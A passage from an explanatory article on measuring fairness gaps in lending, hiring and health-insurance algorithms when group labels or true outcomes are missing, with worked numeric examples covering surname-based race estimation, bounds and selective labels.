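Arif Khan and colleagues observed a similar conflict on the diabetes data. As the share of incomplete training records rose, most imputers reduced the gap in true negative rates (equal in size to the predictive equality gap), but the difference and ratio of selection rates both worsened. A finding that most imputers preserve the TPR gap is therefore weak evidence about their effect on demographic parity.

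The measured gaps also depend on how the groups are defined. In the census income data, non-white women make up 17% of the sample, and the comparison group combines white men, white women and non-white men. If an imputer lowers the TPR equally for white and non-white women, a comparison by sex would show a larger change than this one, because here white women are in the comparison group. Bhatti and colleagues compared groups by one attribute at a time, so even their TPR gaps are not directly comparable with these.

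### Small gaps and weak models

Some of the smallest gaps came with worse performance. BoostClean removed the TPR gap in the census income data, but its F1 score was about 0.08 below that of the other techniques. In Bhatti and colleagues' 2025 results for COMPAS, support vector machines had the smallest gaps on average and the lowest accuracy. The autoencoder in Mangussi and colleagues' study is a more extreme case of this pattern.

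High accuracy can hide a low true positive rate (TPR), as it did on the bank data. The best model was 89% accurate, but predicting that nobody opens a deposit would be right for 88% of customers. The model's F1 score was only 0.32. Together with its accuracy and the base rate of 11.7%, this implies that it found about 22% of the customers who opened a deposit. Deletion and BoostClean both narrowed the TPR gap on these data, but the bank would still have missed most depositors.

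A loss of performance does not explain every difference. On the Adult dataset, Bhatti and colleagues found that random forests and boosting were both more accurate and fairer than logistic regression. In their 2025 tests on imputed data, mode imputation often reduced the gap under MAR with little change in accuracy. The choice of test data is the more likely explanation for that result. To separate these causes, an experiment would have to report TPRs and FPRs for each group, dataset and classifier, on both complete and imputed test data.

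## When group membership or the true outcome is missing

A lender can fill in a missing income and still count the applicant in its fairness metrics. If the missing value is the applicant's group or true outcome, it may not know where to count them. The metrics differ in what they need:

| Metric | Group | Prediction | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal opportunity, predictive equality, equalised odds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
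| Predictive parity | Yes | Yes | Only for people with positive predictions |

Group labels are often missing for legal reasons. US lenders can collect data on race for mortgages but generally not for credit cards, car loans or student loans (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*). US health insurers also lack race data on most of their members, partly because people fear discrimination if they reveal it.

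### Dropping or reporting the unknowns

Suppose the lender with 2,000 applicants tells them its decision and then asks which group they belong to. In group A, 80% of applicants answer, whether they were approved or refused. In group B, 60% of approved applicants answer but only 30% of refused ones do.

| | Approved | Refused | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 400 | 50% |
| Group B | 168 | 216 | 44% |
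| Unknown | 212 | 604 | 26% |

If the auditor drops people whose group is unknown, the measured demographic parity gap is 0.06, while the true gap is 0.22. Reporting them as a third category shows that people who didn't answer fared much worse. But the auditor cannot tell that 616 of these 816 people belong to group B, and so still cannot calculate the true gap.

### Voluntary disclosure in hiring

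In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) describe a fairness monitoring system they developed with the job platform InfoJobs. They explain that the EU's AI Act requires providers to monitor hiring systems after release, but allows them to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias only during development. Relying on applicants' consent is also legally doubtful, because they may feel they cannot refuse an employer.

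In their design, candidates learn the hiring result before an independent organisation asks them for the data. Software then splits each answer into two numbers, neither of which reveals the answer on its own. If the code for a group is 2 and the software draws the random number 17, the employer stores 19 and the independent organisation stores −17. A cryptographic method combines the two sets of numbers to calculate the metrics without showing anyone's answer to either party. People who decline get a dummy code, so the employer can't tell who answered, and the calculation leaves them out.

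The trial covered 1,778,532 applications from the first half of 2024 and took about 46 minutes. It used only age and gender, which candidates could already give the platform voluntarily, and the company itself acted as the independent organisation. The trial therefore showed that the calculation is practical at scale, but not how many candidates would disclose their ethnicity or who would decline.

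For bias from non-disclosure, He and colleagues suggest reweighting, predicting the missing groups, using group probabilities or reporting bounds. They think the hardest case is when disclosure depends on the group itself. This distorts a group's apparent share of the candidates. If half the candidates are women, and 50% of women and 80% of men disclose their gender, women make up only 38% of those who disclose. But each group's selection rate is still correct on average unless disclosure also depends on the decision, as it did in the lender's survey.

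Equal opportunity raised another problem because it requires knowing which candidates are qualified. The industry team could not feasibly check this by hand at such a scale, so they expected to rely on algorithmic matching scores, which may be biased.

### An audit with race missing for 87% of cases

US health insurers check that some treatments are medically necessary before agreeing to cover them, a step called prior authorisation. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, audited software that either recommends approval or passes a case to a person. Human reviewers had judged all 7,166 cases, so the reference outcome was never missing. Race was missing in 86.9% of cases, and socioeconomic status, which the auditors inferred from the type of insurance, was missing in 65.2%.

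The audit compared how often the software disagreed with the reviewers. It did not compare approval rates, because medical need can differ between groups for good reasons. When it compared racial groups, it dropped cases with no recorded race. When it compared other groups and used race only as an adjustment, it kept those cases in an "Unknown" category, then repeated the analysis without them. Dropping them made the 95% confidence intervals much wider:

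| Groups compared, adjusting for race | Interval width with "Unknown" | Interval width without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2.4 points | 7.2 points |
| Age | 2.5 points | 8.5 points |
| Socioeconomic status | 4.9 points | 21.1 points |

Selvaraj and colleagues had decided in advance that differences of up to five percentage points were acceptable. With the "Unknown" category, all three intervals were within that range. Without it, the intervals for age and socioeconomic status extended beyond it. (The audit's text describes the result for sex as more precise without the category, but its tables show the opposite.)

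The narrower intervals are not necessarily more trustworthy. Most cases have no recorded race, so coding them as "Unknown" means treating most patients as if they belonged to one racial group, and the analysis hardly adjusts for race.

The category also cannot help with the comparison by race, because only 164 non-white and 757 white patients remained. Their error rates were 6.7% and 7.3%, but the interval for the difference was more than eight percentage points wide, and the audit rightly calls the result inconclusive. The overall error rate also combines 230 wrong approvals with 203 unnecessary referrals to a person, so groups with equal error rates could have different true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR).

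### Guessing race from surname and address

If nobody has asked for people's race, an auditor can estimate it. The best-known method in the US, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, does this using census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose groups A and B are equally large. An applicant shares a surname with 3 in 1,000 people in A and 1 in 1,000 in B, and a neighbourhood with 2% of A and 4% of B. If surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group, the odds that the applicant is in A are (3 × 2) to (1 × 4), a probability of 60%. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used this method in a case against the car lender Ally Bank that led to a $98 million settlement.

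The auditor can then assign each person to the likelier group or count them partly in both, here as 0.6 of a person in A and 0.4 in B. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, show why the first approach, hard assignment, can go badly wrong. In their examples, 70 members of group A and 30 of group B live in a rich neighbourhood, and 30 members of A and 70 of B live in a poor one. Hard assignment puts everyone in the rich neighbourhood in group A and everyone in the poor one in group B. The first two policies below are theirs, and the third shows that the gap can also shrink:

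| Approval rates | True gap | Hard assignment | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich: everyone. Poor: nobody | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Rich: A 70%, B 80%. Poor: A 20%, B 30% | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Rich: A 80%, B 30%. Poor: A 70%, B 20% | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Under the first policy, hard assignment counts the 30 approved members of B as members of A and the 30 refused members of A as members of B, and both mistakes widen the gap. Under the third policy, the people it moves into A have a low approval rate and those it moves into B have a high one, so the gap narrows.

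If the probabilities are right, weighting can err only if decisions differ by group among people with the same surname and neighbourhood. If members of A do better than members of B who share their surname and neighbourhood, weighting understates A's advantage. An auditor of an algorithm can avoid this error by estimating group probabilities from all the algorithm's inputs, since people with the same inputs get the same decision. This is harder when a person makes the decision, or when the outside data on group membership don't include those inputs.

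Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications that included the applicants' race, using only neighbourhood to estimate it. Hard assignment overstated the gaps between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Raising the probability required to assign someone to a group made the overstatement worse, and a 90% threshold left 63% of applicants unclassified. A lower threshold reduced the error only because opposing mistakes partly cancelled out, so it might not help on other data.

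### How far group proxies can narrow the gap

Kallus and colleagues prove that proxies such as surname and neighbourhood generally cannot determine the gap exactly, however many records the auditor has. They instead calculate every gap that is consistent with the data. Suppose n people live in a neighbourhood, of whom n_A belong to group A, and the lender approves k people. The number of approved people from A must then be between:

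max(0, n_A + k − n) and min(n_A, k)

Under the second policy, the lender approves 73 people in the rich neighbourhood and 27 in the poor one. Between 43 and 70 of the 73, and between 0 and 27 of the 27, could belong to group A. Group A's selection rate is therefore between 43% and 97%. Since the lender approves 100 people in total, B's rate falls from 57% to 3% as A's rises, and the gap is between −0.14 and 0.94. Under the first policy, both bounds are 0.40 because the neighbourhood determines every decision.

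These bounds are often tighter than worst-case bounds that ignore the proxies, but they may still be too wide to be useful. On a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, with county and income as proxies for race, all the ranges for the demographic parity gap were wide and included zero. Better proxies gave clearer results for a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Using genetic data, Kallus and colleagues could tell that, among patients who needed a high dose, the model was less likely to identify Asian patients than others. Few auditors will have such informative data. The link between proxies and race must also be the same in the outside data as among the people in the audit.

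### Outcomes that depend on past decisions

Some outcomes become known only after certain decisions, such as repayment after a loan approval. Researchers call these selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists similar cases in medical testing, hiring, child welfare and policing.

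Once the lender with 2,000 applicants uses its model, it can fill in only part of the confusion matrix:

| | A: approved | A: refused | B: approved | B: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 400 | ? | 210 | ? |
| Would default | 100 | ? | 70 | ? |
| All applicants | 500 | 500 | 280 | 720 |

The selection rates are still 50% and 28%, and the lender also knows that 80% of its loans in A and 75% in B were good. But it cannot calculate either group's TPR or FPR. If it used only the people it approved, all four rates would be 100% and the gaps would be zero. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the equal opportunity gap is always zero when calculated only from approved people, however unfair the decisions are.

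The lender could instead test the model before using it, on people whom its loan officers approved in the past. Suppose the officers approved 500 of the 1,000 applicants in group A but only 200 in group B, mostly those with the strongest applications:

| | A: past borrowers | A: all applicants | B: past borrowers | B: all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 82% (328 of 400) | 80% | 90% (135 of 150) | 70% |
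| FPR | 40% (40 of 100) | 20% | 40% (20 of 50) | 10% |
| Selection rate | 74% (368 of 500) | 50% | 78% (155 of 200) | 28% |

On past borrowers, the equal opportunity gap is −0.08 instead of 0.10, and the predictive equality gap is zero instead of 0.10. The model easily identifies the repayers in B whom the officers approved, but it misses half of the 150 they refused. The demographic parity gap is also wrong if the lender uses only past borrowers, but the lender can measure the selection rates correctly if it has kept the refused applications and runs the model on them too.

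Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, found a similar problem using 7,414 personal loan applications to an Australian bank, which had funded 45% of them. They simulated funding decisions and defaults so they knew every outcome. For every method they tried, testing only on funded applicants understated the differences in average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged areas and other applicants. They also note that the public COMPAS data omit defendants who stayed in jail, so error rates from those data describe only released defendants.

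### Remedies for missing outcomes

There are four main remedies, each with its own assumptions:

| Remedy | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Impute the missing outcomes | Approved and refused people with the same recorded features repay equally often, the lender approved some people of every kind, and the outcome model is accurate |
| Reweight the approved people | The first two conditions above, and accurate estimates of each person's chance of approval |
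| Calculate bounds | Nothing about the missing outcomes, though tighter bounds need outside knowledge |
| Approve some people at random | Everyone has a known chance of approval above zero, and only chance decides who gets the extra loans |

Lenders call the first two reject inference. To impute outcomes, the lender trains a model on past borrowers and uses it to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues show how prediction errors affect the measured TPR:

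measured TPR = true TPR × [1 − (refusal rate × average error) ÷ measured base rate]

The average error is the predicted repayment rate of refused applicants minus the true rate. Suppose the prediction is 7.5 percentage points too low in both groups. In group B, 12.5% of the 720 refused applicants would repay, or 90 people, but the lender predicts 5%, or 36. The measured TPR is then 210 ÷ 246 = 0.85 instead of 0.70. In group A, it rises only from 0.80 to 0.86. The measured equal opportunity gap is therefore 0.01 instead of 0.10, even though the average error is the same in both groups. A lender that trains its model to reduce the measured gap could exploit such errors without treating anyone more fairly.

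In Coston and colleagues' experiment, models that used imputed outcomes ranked applicants better than models trained only on funded loans. They also had smaller disparities than a reweighting method with similar accuracy. But the simulated funding decisions depended only on recorded features, so the main assumption was true by design. The results could be worse with real loan officers or judges, who may act on unrecorded information.

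Reweighting works as it does for incomplete records, and approved people stand in for similar people who were refused. If the officers approved only one of 100 similar applicants, that person counts 100 times, and whether they default can change the measured rates considerably. Valdrighi and colleagues reduce this problem by combining data from all the lender's earlier decision rules, since some may have approved people whom others refused.

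Bounds avoid these assumptions but can be very wide. If anywhere from none to all of the refused applicants would have repaid, the TPR is between 0.44 and 1 in group A and between 0.23 and 1 in group B, so the equal opportunity gap could be anywhere from −0.56 to 0.77. If outside data showed that between 10% and 25% of refused applicants in each group would have repaid, the gap would be between 0.02 and 0.35, and the lender would know that the model favours repayers in group A, but not by how much.

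Comparing two models can require less information than measuring one. If they differ only in their decisions about past borrowers, the missing outcomes add the same number of errors to both. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, develop a general test of whether a current model could already achieve the best possible trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity. If the data rule this out, their method constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups without widening the demographic parity gap, whatever the missing outcomes are. The result is theoretical so far, and the software is still in development.

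A lender can observe some of the missing outcomes by approving a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Suppose it lends to a random 72 of the 720 refused applicants in B, and nine repay. It can then estimate that 12.5% of all 720 would have repaid, which gives the correct TPR of 0.70. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the TPR is wide, at about 0.59 to 0.86. The lender also makes 63 bad loans, which may harm the borrowers as well as the lender. Valdrighi and colleagues include this kind of exploration in a learning algorithm. In partly simulated tests, it was about as fair as an algorithm with access to every outcome.

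To limit its losses, the lender could give applicants just below the cut-off a 20% chance of a loan and everyone else it would refuse a 2% chance. It would then count each borrower from the first group five times and each from the second 50 times, so the estimates would depend heavily on a few people from the second group. Random decisions would be much harder to justify in bail or child protection, where a wrong decision can put someone in danger.
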